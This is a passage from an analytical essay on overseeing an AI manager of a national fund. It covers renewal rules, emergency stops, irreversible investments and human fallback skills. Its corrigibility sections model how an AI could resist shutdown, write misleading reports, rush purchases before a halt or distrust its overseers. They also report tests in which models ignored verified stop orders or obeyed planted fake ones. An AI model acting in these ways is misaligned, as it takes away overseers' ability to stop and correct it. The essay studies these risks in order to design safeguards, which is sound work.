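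A fixed term also fits AI badly, because developers now replace their leading models within months. If a new version arrived every four months, a four-year term would cover 12 of them, and legislators would have examined only the first. For AI governance in general, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest conditions that would signal when to intervene, such as market concentration above a set level. A fund could similarly require a new decision on its manager after particular events.

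| What prompts renewal | What it can catch | What it can miss | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Slow problems that nobody has reported | A fault that appears just after renewal | Lobby or raise payouts beforehand |
| A new model version | A change in how the AI chooses investments | A fault in the data or the mandate | Call a large change a minor update |
| A broken risk limit | Risks that the fund's own figures show | Losses that wrong valuations hide | Value assets so that the limit seems intact |
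| A failed audit | Wrong valuations | Faults in the auditor's own methods | Appoint an auditor who will give the desired answer |

In the bad loans example, the faulty data feed might have kept the fund's figures from ever showing a broken limit. An audit using separate data could have caught the problem, but if the auditor had used the same feed, only a fixed renewal date would have forced anyone to look again. Events can therefore trigger an early renewal, but they shouldn't replace the fixed date.

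A vote in the legislature on every new version would soon become a formality. It might also lead the fund to put off updates that fix security flaws. The board could instead approve small changes itself and send only large ones to the legislature. The board should measure each change against the version the legislature last approved, since 12 updates that each moved 1.5 percent of the fund into shipyards would move 18 percent in total.

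Not every event should end the manager's authority at once. Under the *Pension Schemes Act 2026*, a regulator can send trustees a "risk notice" if it sees a problem likely to make certain schemes lose their official approval. The trustees must then submit a plan to fix it by a set date, and the regulator can demand a better plan or order them to carry it out. A fund could treat a small breach in the same way and keep automatic expiry for a failed audit or a missed deadline. The law would have to define both precisely, because a minister who could decide what counts as a failed audit could end the manager's term at any time.

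## Emergency stops and whether an AI accepts them

Audits and renewal votes take months, but software that trades by itself can lose large sums in under an hour. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, began sending millions of unintended orders. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million.

The program couldn't resist its owners or hide anything from them. They were slow to stop it because they didn't know what had gone wrong and had no procedure for doing so. An AI manager might also have a reason to avoid being stopped.

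### How Knight Capital lost control

In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to a piece of code called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using the code in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg sent out a large customer order as a series of small ones and used a counter to stop once it had traded enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

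In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so the eighth server ran that old code when the market opened on 1 August. Without its counter, the code kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order.

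Staff then looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse because the old code started running there too. Knight would probably have lost far less if it had cut its connection to the market before looking for the fault. A fund's board could likewise halt purchases of doubtful loans before it knew whether the manager or its critics were right.

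### Limits that block orders automatically

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, two years before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers that connect directly to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight had some controls, but not enough at the last point before its orders reached the market. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

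In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must also have a kill switch, a function that cancels all their unexecuted orders at once. It doesn't undo completed trades, and Knight had made millions of them. A fund's switch would also need to block new orders.

The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left its program with those that went in. A fund could check an AI manager similarly, by matching each trade to a recorded decision and to the limits in the mandate. This could catch a runaway program within seconds, but not the bad loan book, because the AI had decided to buy those loans.

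### Halts at a set threshold

US exchanges have a circuit breaker that automatically stops trading across the whole market. It halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The SEC made the current rules permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022).

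Exchanges have found it hard to choose thresholds for halting trading. In 1997 trading halted after the market fell about 4.5 percent. SEC staff later judged that drop too small to justify a halt, so the exchanges raised the first threshold to 10 percent. In May 2010 the market dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes, without a halt. The exchanges then lowered the first threshold to 7 percent.

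A halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that a halt would leave them unable to sell. As the market nears the threshold, some of them sell early, which pushes prices closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached a threshold. China introduced a 5 percent threshold in January 2016, which halted trading on two of the first four days, and soon abolished it, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

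The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, had instead found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, and it had too little data to judge the 20 percent threshold. On all four days in March 2020, prices fell further after trading resumed, which suggests that the 7 percent threshold hadn't drawn them down. The exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, also reported that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

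Neither side has settled whether fear of a halt makes investors sell faster. Further falls after a halt show that investors had other reasons to sell, but they don't show whether this fear added to the selling. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the market opening, which left little trading beforehand to study. On the other side, it is hard to tell from the futures data how much the threshold added to volatility, which usually rises in a large fall anyway.

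If a fund law halted the AI manager after a published loss and moved the fund's money into an index, it could prompt early selling, as a known expiry date could. A loss is also weak evidence that the manager is faulty. A fund with 70 percent of its money in shares would lose 4.9 percent on a day when shares fell 7 percent, even if its manager did nothing wrong.

Chen recommends setting wider thresholds where markets are normally more volatile, and looking for direct evidence of disorder, not just at prices. For a fund, such evidence might be a trade with no matching decision, or an auditor's valuation far below the manager's. A stop triggered by this evidence would be harder for outsiders to predict, and an ordinary crash wouldn't set it off.

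### Stopping an act before it binds

Where people have to order the stop, they need enough time to do it. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, give a condition for people who monitor an automated payment system:

detection + notification + assessment + stopping ≤ time from the event until the act becomes binding

Suppose an AI manager agrees at 9 a.m. to buy a bundle of loans, and the contract becomes binding at 5 p.m. An auditor's system takes three hours to spot a problem and half an hour to alert the right official. The official needs four hours to assess the warning and one hour to block the contract. The process takes eight and a half hours, so the stop comes half an hour too late. If the law made large loan contracts wait until the next morning, the official would have plenty of time.

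A delay like this does little harm when making a loan, but it would be a nuisance when trading listed shares, because their prices change all the time. A share trade can become binding in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for any person to meet the condition, so the fund has to rely on automatic limits. A takeover of a whole company usually takes months, which gives people time to object.

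The people monitoring the system also need the power to stop it, enough staff and enough information. In the example of the bad loan book, the bank supervisor had the information and the board had the power, but nobody had both, so faster software wouldn't have helped.

Kurz and colleagues also warn against relying on an outdated approval. Suppose the AI approves a purchase at 10 a.m., the board stops the AI at 11, and a separate payment system completes the purchase at noon because it still has the 10 a.m. approval on file. The payment system should check just before paying that the AI still has authority. In 123 invented cases where an up-to-date check blocked a payment, a system that reused the earlier information let 23 through. The cases show how the error arises, but not how often it would happen at a real bank.

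A stop can also arrive while a payment is on its way. If nobody knows whether the payment went through, the fund should count the money as spent until it finds out. Otherwise it might promise the same money to someone else.

### What a halt leaves running

A halted fund still has bills to pay and votes to cast, and both matter more if it owns whole companies. Some of the bills are capital calls, which are demands for money the fund has already promised to an investment firm or project.

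| Activity | What happens if this stops too | A possible rule during a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in companies | A company with no other shareholders may be unable to elect directors | Vote only on what the law requires, under a policy set in advance |
| Capital calls | The fund breaks its contracts and may lose part of its stake | Pay for old promises but make no new ones |
| Payouts to households | People lose income within a month | Pay an amount based on the last outside valuation |

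Norway's fund could miss most shareholder votes without much harm because it usually owns a small stake, and other investors would decide. In an economy where one fund owned most of the companies, a missed vote could leave an electricity company without a board. Someone would have to be ready to vote in the AI's place.

Exceptions for earlier promises could also weaken the stop. If the AI had promised $10 billion to a project over five years, the fund would still have to pay $2 billion a year after the stop. A minister might also claim that a rescue of the failing shipbuilder was an old promise. The law could prevent this by exempting only payments that the fund had recorded with an outside auditor before the stop.

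### Why an AI might avoid a stop

An AI manager that writes reports and plans years ahead could affect whether anyone orders a stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave an influential account of an AI that wouldn't misuse this power. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate the people who built it. If a safety device such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes, so any AI system it creates must be corrigible too.

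Most goals give an AI some reason to resist an emergency stop. An AI that aims for the highest return and expects to invest better than the index would resist because a stop would lower the return, even if it had no fear of death. Hiding a bad loan that might trigger a stop would also help it reach its goal.

The obvious remedy is to reward the AI for obeying the stop, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose an AI expects a score of 100 if it keeps running. If it reports honestly, the board has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. A falsely reassuring report cuts that chance to 10 percent, and a falsely alarming one raises it to 90 percent. Producing either false report takes effort, which lowers the AI's score to 95 if it keeps running.

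| Score for obeying a stop | Honest report | Reassuring report | Alarming report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

An AI that is rewarded for being stopped does best by preventing the stop if the reward is low and by provoking one if it is high. It does best by being honest only when the reward is close to what it could gain by continuing. But that gain would change with every market movement, so the designers would have to keep adjusting the reward. Soares and colleagues examined several such schemes and found none that met all their conditions.

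They also doubted that penalties for deception would work. An AI with a reason to mislead the board would still gain from finding a way to mislead that the penalty didn't cover. For example, it might report every figure accurately but put the worst loans in an appendix that nobody reads. They preferred a system that never has a reason to mislead.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed making the AI uncertain about what people want. In their model, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Because the AI's goal is to do what is best for the person, the person's decision to switch it off is useful evidence that the action was a bad idea.

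Suppose an AI manager is considering a purchase with a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to the public and a 30 percent chance of costing it 20. Buying at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits for a perfect judge, the purchase goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

Real judges make mistakes. If one gets a share e of both good and bad cases wrong, waiting is worth

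7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. The AI is so unsure that it should defer even to a fairly poor judge. As it becomes more confident, it gains less from waiting.

| Chance that the purchase is good | Value of buying at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1 | 7 | 46 percent |
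| 95 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10 percent |
| 99 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 percent |

An AI that is 99 percent sure its action is right will accept correction only from someone who is almost never wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. A highly capable AI fund manager might come to see a finance minister as similarly unfit to overrule it.

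Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at its job. The model also assumes that the AI can learn what people want only from their decision to press the switch. An AI with other ways to find out, such as a fund manager with many sources of information, might disable the switch, look for the answer and then decide for itself.

### Overseers the AI distrusts

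The AI itself estimates the error rate in this calculation. It would assign a high rate to a minister who has demanded favours before, and to a board that the minister had filled with friends, even when that board correctly stopped a bad purchase.

A faulty AI would also misjudge good overseers, and it would resist them most when its fault was serious and they were right. Suppose its data feed makes bad loans look healthy, and the board blocks ten of them. The AI would count each block as a mistake, raise its estimate of the board's error rate and become less willing to accept the next stop.

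Outsiders could exploit the same weakness. A borrower who wants the loans to continue could publish false stories about the board's incompetence and hope the AI reads them.

An AI manager should stop when the legally authorised body tells it to, whatever its opinion of the people giving the order, and even if it thinks the order is a mistake. The law would have to deal with abusive stops through measures such as guaranteed payouts and time limits.

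A rule that the manager must stop when told is easier for political opponents to accept than a detailed list of values. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying everything people care about. Parties that disagree about whether a fund should support local industry could still agree on this rule.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to state exactly when an AI would interfere with its own shutdown. The aim is an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise does its job well. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out and criticises Thornley's main theorem.

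The theorem covers an AI that has consistent preferences and judges tampering with the button only by its results. Such an AI will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise, and will try to cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. This is the same pattern as in the example with the reports, but under more general assumptions.

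Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of asking the AI to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI that prefers to keep running might prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request could change what the AI expects to happen by warning it of a danger it had missed, or the AI might care about respecting people's wishes.

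Only the second of these reasons would help much in a fund with unpopular overseers. A warning from a minister whom the AI distrusts may not change its expectations at all, as in the off-switch game. An AI that cared about obeying authorised requests would stop anyway. Thorstad thinks it plausible that AI systems will care enough about this to avoid a catastrophe, but a fund also needs its manager to stop over much smaller matters, such as a disputed loan book.

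Thornley has instead proposed giving the AI no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. It would still prefer a high return to a low one over the same period, but it would give up nothing to gain an extra year. Such a manager would have no reason to lobby to have its mandate renewed. Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly this way in small grid-like games.

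Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. In one example, an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and lets it collect two coins. An ordinary agent always presses the button, but one trained in Thornley's way presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. The loss might be smaller in a fund, since a successor can continue a long-term investment after the AI stops. But the fund would have to reward the AI for handing over its investments in good order. Otherwise, the AI might neglect investments that would pay off only after it left.

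### How current models respond to a stop

In tests, current models usually obey shutdown orders, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown orders into records of AI agents doing software work and having the models continue from that point. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an order came from their authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The worst model failed almost 12 percent of the time on one set.

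Even a low rate of ignoring stops matters if a fund uses many agents at once. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of ignoring a stop, about ten will keep trading. They could do a lot of damage if they all have access to the fund's accounts.

Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still didn't stop. In the tests based on real conversations with software developers, about 61 percent of the failures came after a successful check. Models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One was told to stop because its budget was running out and treated that as a reason to work faster. An AI manager that learned a halt would take effect at noon might similarly rush to complete its purchases by then.

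The models were much less reliable without the signature check. On one set of tasks, the worst model ignored almost half the shutdown orders. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake orders in files that the models had to read. The models that most readily obeyed real orders tended to obey the fake ones too, and one stopped for 26 of 32 fakes. An AI fund manager that behaved this way would be easy to sabotage, because anyone could hide a shutdown order in a company's annual report. A fund would therefore need signed orders, and a law would have to specify who holds the signing keys if two governments both claim power.

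These were software tasks, and most of the models' commands had no real effects, so the exact rates may not carry over to a fund. Unclear instructions explain some of the resistance in earlier tests. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved maths problems until a script was about to shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 and 2 percent for two of the models but only to 72 percent for the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind then got three leading models to stop resisting altogether by explaining how to comply. But unclear instructions can't explain why a model would verify an order to terminate immediately and then carry on.

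AI models have also become harder to monitor, so overseers may not see a refusal coming.

### What developers and the law require

Developers have published principles that call for their models to accept oversight. In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut them down, though they may object openly. If someone gains control of a model illegitimately, for example by stealing it, the model should stop helping, but it still shouldn't lie, commit sabotage or resist shutdown. In versions of its Model Spec from late 2025, OpenAI bars its models from treating self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

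An AI manager that followed these principles could refuse an unlawful order to buy the failing shipbuilder's shares, but it would still stop if the same minister told it to. The principles describe what developers want, though, and the shutdown tests show that models don't always behave as intended.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but not managing investments, so Article 14 may never apply to an AI fund manager.

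A national fund law would probably need its own emergency-stop requirement. It could order the fund's banks and brokers to reject the AI's instructions as soon as they receive a signed stop, so that the stop works even if the AI ignores it.

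## Investments that cannot be undone

After an emergency stop, a fund still owns everything it has bought. The board may have the power to reverse those purchases, but it also needs a buyer. A fund can sell shares in a large listed company within days at a modest cost. An office block or a private loan may take months to sell, and the buyer will want a discount. The fund may never be able to sell a power station in the wrong place.

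### What it costs to sell shares

A large sale pushes a share's price down. Traders call this price impact and estimate it with a square-root rule:

price move = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here Q is the number of shares sold, V is the number normally traded in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility (the size of a typical daily price change), and Y is a constant close to 1. If σ is 1.5 percent, Y is 1 and the fund sells 20 days' volume, the price falls by about 6.7 percent. Selling four times as much would only double the fall. The fund sells some of its shares before the price has fallen fully, so its average loss is two thirds of the total fall, about 4.5 percent, or $45 million on a $1 billion stake.

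The rule rests mainly on measurement. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, cites studies of shares, currencies, options and Bitcoin that all found the same rule, and puts Y at about 0.5 for US shares. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent averaged 0.489 (an exact square root would be 0.5), and Y averaged 0.84. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated Y at 0.69 for Apple's shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With these values of Y, the price in the example would fall by 2.3 to 5.6 percent, so 6.7 percent is a cautious estimate.

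Tóth and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*. Most investors willing to buy near the current price have already bought, and more are waiting at lower prices. If the number waiting at each price rises in proportion to that price's distance from the current one, a fall twice as large reaches four times as many buyers. Economists and physicists have offered several other explanations but have not agreed on one, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

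### A seller that owns the market

According to Bouchaud, a listed company is typically worth about 200 times the value of its shares traded in a day. Norway's fund owns 1.5 percent of the average company, or about three days' trading volume. With Y at 1, the formula predicts that selling the whole stake would lower the price by about 2.6 percent. For a fund that owned 60 percent, or 120 days' volume, it predicts a fall of only 16 percent.

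That second figure is far too optimistic. The rule describes sales that usually last minutes or days and make up a small part of trading during that time. If the larger fund limited its sales to a tenth of daily trading, it would need 1,200 trading days, or nearly five years. Bouchaud expects the price to fall in proportion to the amount sold over long periods, because investors lower what they will pay as the market falls.

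The rule also works only if buyers have money. Investors can pay for one company's shares by selling another's, but not if the fund is selling shares in every company. Bouchaud discusses estimates by Gabaix and Koijen that selling $1 of a single company's shares lowers its value by about $1, while selling $1 of the whole market lowers the market's value by about $5. By that estimate, selling 1 percent of the market would cut share prices by about 5 percent. The same estimate implies that selling 20 percent would make every company worthless, so it can't hold for very large sales. Nobody has measured what would happen if the seller owned most of the market and no buyer of similar size existed.

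The published value of an economy-wide fund would therefore be a poor measure of how much money its overseers could get back. If they lost confidence in the manager, they could transfer the shares to another public manager without selling them. That would change who controls the companies, but it wouldn't recover money from a bad investment.

### Private assets and real capital

Private assets are hard to value even when nobody is in a hurry to sell. According to NBIM's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026), Norway's fund had 371 billion kroner in unlisted property in June. Outside valuers use models to estimate the buildings' value. If rents were 2 percent lower and buyers wanted a yearly return 0.25 percentage points higher, the property would be worth 6.4 percent less, or about 24 billion kroner. NBIM considers both changes reasonable alternative assumptions. A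 buyer who knew that the fund had to sell quickly could demand a much larger discount.

Selling a factory or power station may also fail to recover the owner's loss. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the likely buyers are other steel companies, which face the same fall in demand and so would pay less for the plant.

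Closing a factory can be just as permanent. If an AI manager closes one by mistake, the board can order it reopened, but by then the workers may have found other jobs and the customers other suppliers. Unlisted property and energy projects make up only about 2 percent of Norway's fund, but assets of this kind could make up most of an economy-wide fund.

### Norway's order to leave Russia

Even listed shares can become impossible to sell. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Norway's finance ministry told the central bank to freeze the fund's Russian investments and plan how to sell all of them. Russia banned share sales on the Moscow exchange the same day, according to the ministry's *The Government Pension Fund Global to exit Russia* (2022).

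The fund's Russian shares were worth about 27 billion kroner at the end of 2021. By 3 March, NBIM's leaders estimated their value at 2.5 billion, IPE reported. On 15 March, Norges Bank told the ministry in a letter, *The Government Pension Fund Global's investments in Russia* (2022), that it could not begin selling.

In August 2024, Norges Bank was still unable to propose a general plan. By then it valued the fund's Russian shares at 1.5 billion kroner, according to a later letter, *The Government Pension Fund Global’s investments in Russia* (2024). The fund also held 3.2 billion kroner's worth of roubles from dividends paid since the invasion, most of it inaccessible in a Russian depository.

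Norway's own freeze was one of the obstacles. The ministry had ordered the bank to freeze its Russian investments on the same day it ordered their sale, and the freeze blocked even the few sales that might have been possible. The bank asked for permission to sell a few securities in November 2023, and in August 2024 it asked to sell others whenever it found an opportunity. The ministry agreed to such sales in December 2024, provided they complied with sanctions, according to Fouche in *Norway's wealth fund can start selling Russian stocks, finance ministry says*.

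Lifting the freeze didn't produce buyers. Sanctions ruled out many potential buyers, and a deputy governor of Russia's central bank told Reuters that any sale inside Russia would need permission from a government commission. Shares sold to a foreigner outside Russia would stay frozen. At the end of 2025 the fund still owned shares in 46 companies on the Moscow exchange, according to ArcticToday's *Norway’s wealth fund stuck with stocks in 46 Russian companies*. NBIM reported that the fund's Russian shares were worth 1.4 billion kroner in June 2026, the same as six months earlier.

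The ministry had clear authority and a manager willing to obey, but a foreign government had taken away the means of carrying out the order, so stronger legal powers would not have helped. A Norwegian government committee warned in 2022 that large state funds may be more likely than private investors to have their assets frozen or confiscated, though it found no evidence of a general pattern, according to NBIM's *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

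### The value of waiting

A fund has more reason to delay a purchase that it may be unable to undo. A project might cost 100 and return either 160 or 60, with equal chance. Investing now is worth 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 10 on average. If the fund can wait one period and learn which return it will get, it invests only if the return is 160, and gains 60. If a gain one period away counts for 95 percent of a gain today (a discount factor of 0.95), waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 60 = 28.5 on average.

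The fund can easily miss this if it replaces the uncertain return with its average, 110. Waiting then seems worth only 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the fund invests at once. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that this shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions, even by people who don't mind risk. One of Henry's examples was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a similar argument the same year about whether to develop land or preserve it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted taking the shortcut too, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts".

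Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea for business investment in a 1994 book. They compared an opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the full cost of the project is 100 plus the option's value of 28.5. That total of 128.5 is more than the expected return of 110.

The two traditions measure slightly different things. Arrow, Fisher and Henry measure the gain from learning while the fund waits, 28.5 − 9.5 = 19. Dixit and Pindyck measure the net gain from waiting instead of investing, 28.5 − 10 = 18.5. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) showed how the two differ, though Fisher had treated them as equivalent. The gap of 0.5 here is the cost of delaying a project with an average profit of 10.

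Being able to reverse the investment can replace some of the value of waiting, depending on the resale price. For example, the fund might invest now, learn one period later that the return will be 60, and be able to sell the project to someone with a different use for it.

| Resale price in the bad case | Value of investing now | Value added by the power to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 25.1 | 15.1 |
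| 80 | 18 | 8 |
| 60 or less | 10 | 0 |

A warehouse might be in the top row and a steel plant in the bottom row, even though the board could have the same legal power over both.

An AI manager that maximises expected return could commit too early even if it allows for its own future learning. Its overseers may discover something that it never would, as the bank supervisor did about the bad loans. If the AI ignores their later chance to correct it, it undervalues waiting. Overconfidence can also make it commit too early. In this example, waiting is better unless the chance of the good outcome is above 93 percent, so an AI that wrongly put it at 97 percent would invest at once.

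An AI that expected the board to cancel a power station might rush to sign the building contracts first, much as it might rush its purchases before a halt, and it could do so without disobeying anyone.

### Limits on irreversible commitments

A fund law could cap the money that the manager may commit irreversibly each year. If the cap were 2 percent of the fund and a fault in the manager took three years to discover, the manager could lock up at most 6 percent in that time. The cap should count only what the fund couldn't recover. A $1 billion power station that would resell for $300 million would use up $700 million of the cap, while $1 billion of shares that would resell for $955 million would use up $45 million. Someone other than the manager would have to estimate the resale prices. The cap should also cover closures, long contracts and guarantees, or the manager could make irreversible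 commitments through those.

A cap forces the fund to turn down good projects once it reaches the limit. If an economy-wide fund's machines and buildings last 20 years on average, the fund must replace about 5 percent of them every year just to keep the economy the same size. A 2 percent cap would shrink the economy unless it exempted replacements. But with that exemption, the manager could avoid the cap by describing a new factory as a replacement for an old one.

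Staged funding lets overseers learn something before the fund spends most of the money. In an example from Pindyck's *Lectures on Real Options* (2008), a first phase costs 125 and has an even chance of success. The company can invest another 1,000 in a project worth 2,500 if the first phase succeeds, and stops if it fails. At a discount rate of 30 percent, this plan is worth 452, but it would be worth only about 67 if the company had to commit the 1,000 in advance.

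The board has less reason to cancel a bad project if most of the money is spent in the first stage. Suppose a power station costs 100, and after the first stage the board learns that it will return only 50. If the fund has spent 10, finishing would cost another 90, so the board should stop and lose 10. If the fund has spent 60, finishing would cost only another 40, so the board should finish and lose 50 overall. An AI could therefore make its projects harder to cancel by putting most of the spending in the first stage. But with small stages, builders charge more because the customer may cancel, and the project takes longer.

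A compulsory delay between decision and execution, like the overnight wait for large loan contracts, would also suit a power station, which takes years to build anyway. If a project is already certain to gain 60, waiting one period costs 3 at the same discount factor. A public delay is more expensive for shares, because other traders can sell before the fund does. Norway's fund usually sells all its shares in a company before announcing the exclusion. It made its first exception in December 2024 with the steelmaker Evraz, whose shares it had been unable to sell, according to Solsvik and Fouche in *Norway should begin process of divesting Russian assets, central bank says*.

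The law could also require human consent for commitments above a certain size, so that errors in human review would affect relatively few decisions. But if the limit were $1 billion, the manager could split a $9 billion project into ten contracts of $900 million, so the law would have to treat related contracts as one commitment. A minister could trade consent for a favour, as with the power to freeze the fund, so it would be safer to leave consent to a board that has to publish its reasons and decide by a deadline.

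### When waiting does the damage

All these limits assume that the fund can invest later, but sometimes it can't. A rival may take the only good site, or skilled workers may leave the country. The OECD points out that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it affects can be irreversible. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Bernanke concluded that a company should invest when delay would cost more than the information from waiting is worth.

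In the example with returns of 160 or 60, waiting is better unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 65 percent. But if the good outcome has an 80 percent chance, investing now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 45.6, so even a 13 percent chance of losing the opportunity makes investing now better. The income lost by waiting also matters. Pindyck describes a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the company should wait if the factory costs $800, but build at once if it costs less than $642.

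An AI manager should therefore report what the country might lose by waiting as well as by committing. Auditors should check some of the projects it rejected or postponed, because a mistake there is harder to notice than a failed power station.

A minister could use the same reasoning to demand a rescue of the shipbuilder, since a closed yard may never reopen. Suppose keeping the yard open for a year costs 5, after which new orders might make it worth 40. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rescue is worthwhile if the chance of those orders exceeds about 13 percent. The minister might claim 20 percent, while the AI might estimate 5 percent. The board could ask the minister to name the expected customers, and pay for at most one year before reviewing the order book.

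## Keeping people able to run the fund

A board that dismisses an AI manager needs someone else who can take over the fund immediately. If nobody knows which payments are due or how to value the loans, the board may have to keep a manager it no longer trusts, even if it has the legal right to dismiss it. Using that right therefore depends on fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, data and systems needed to run the fund without the AI.

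### Skills that fade without practice

Automating a job takes away the practice that people need to do it well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where a computer handled normal running and people took over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has only watched the computer for years tends to overshoot and then has to correct. Because people take over when there is already a problem, they need more skill than usual.

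People who take over the fund also need to know what has been happening in it. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Preparing to take over a loan book would take much longer, because the new manager has to learn which borrowers are late and what the old manager promised them.

The first people to monitor an automated plant can rely on skills from their earlier work, but their successors can't. Suppose a tenth of a fund's staff leave each year, and their replacements learn only to monitor the AI. After ten years, about 35 percent of the staff will have run the fund themselves, and after 20 years about 12 percent, though the board's legal power to remove the AI will not have changed.

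Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. For example, an AI manager might cover missed loan payments by selling good shares, leaving its human successors with little they could sell quickly.

### Evidence from doctors and pilots

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that reported a loss of skill among doctors who used AI to spot growths in the bowel. The study included 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and covered 1,443 examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups of patients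 may have differed.

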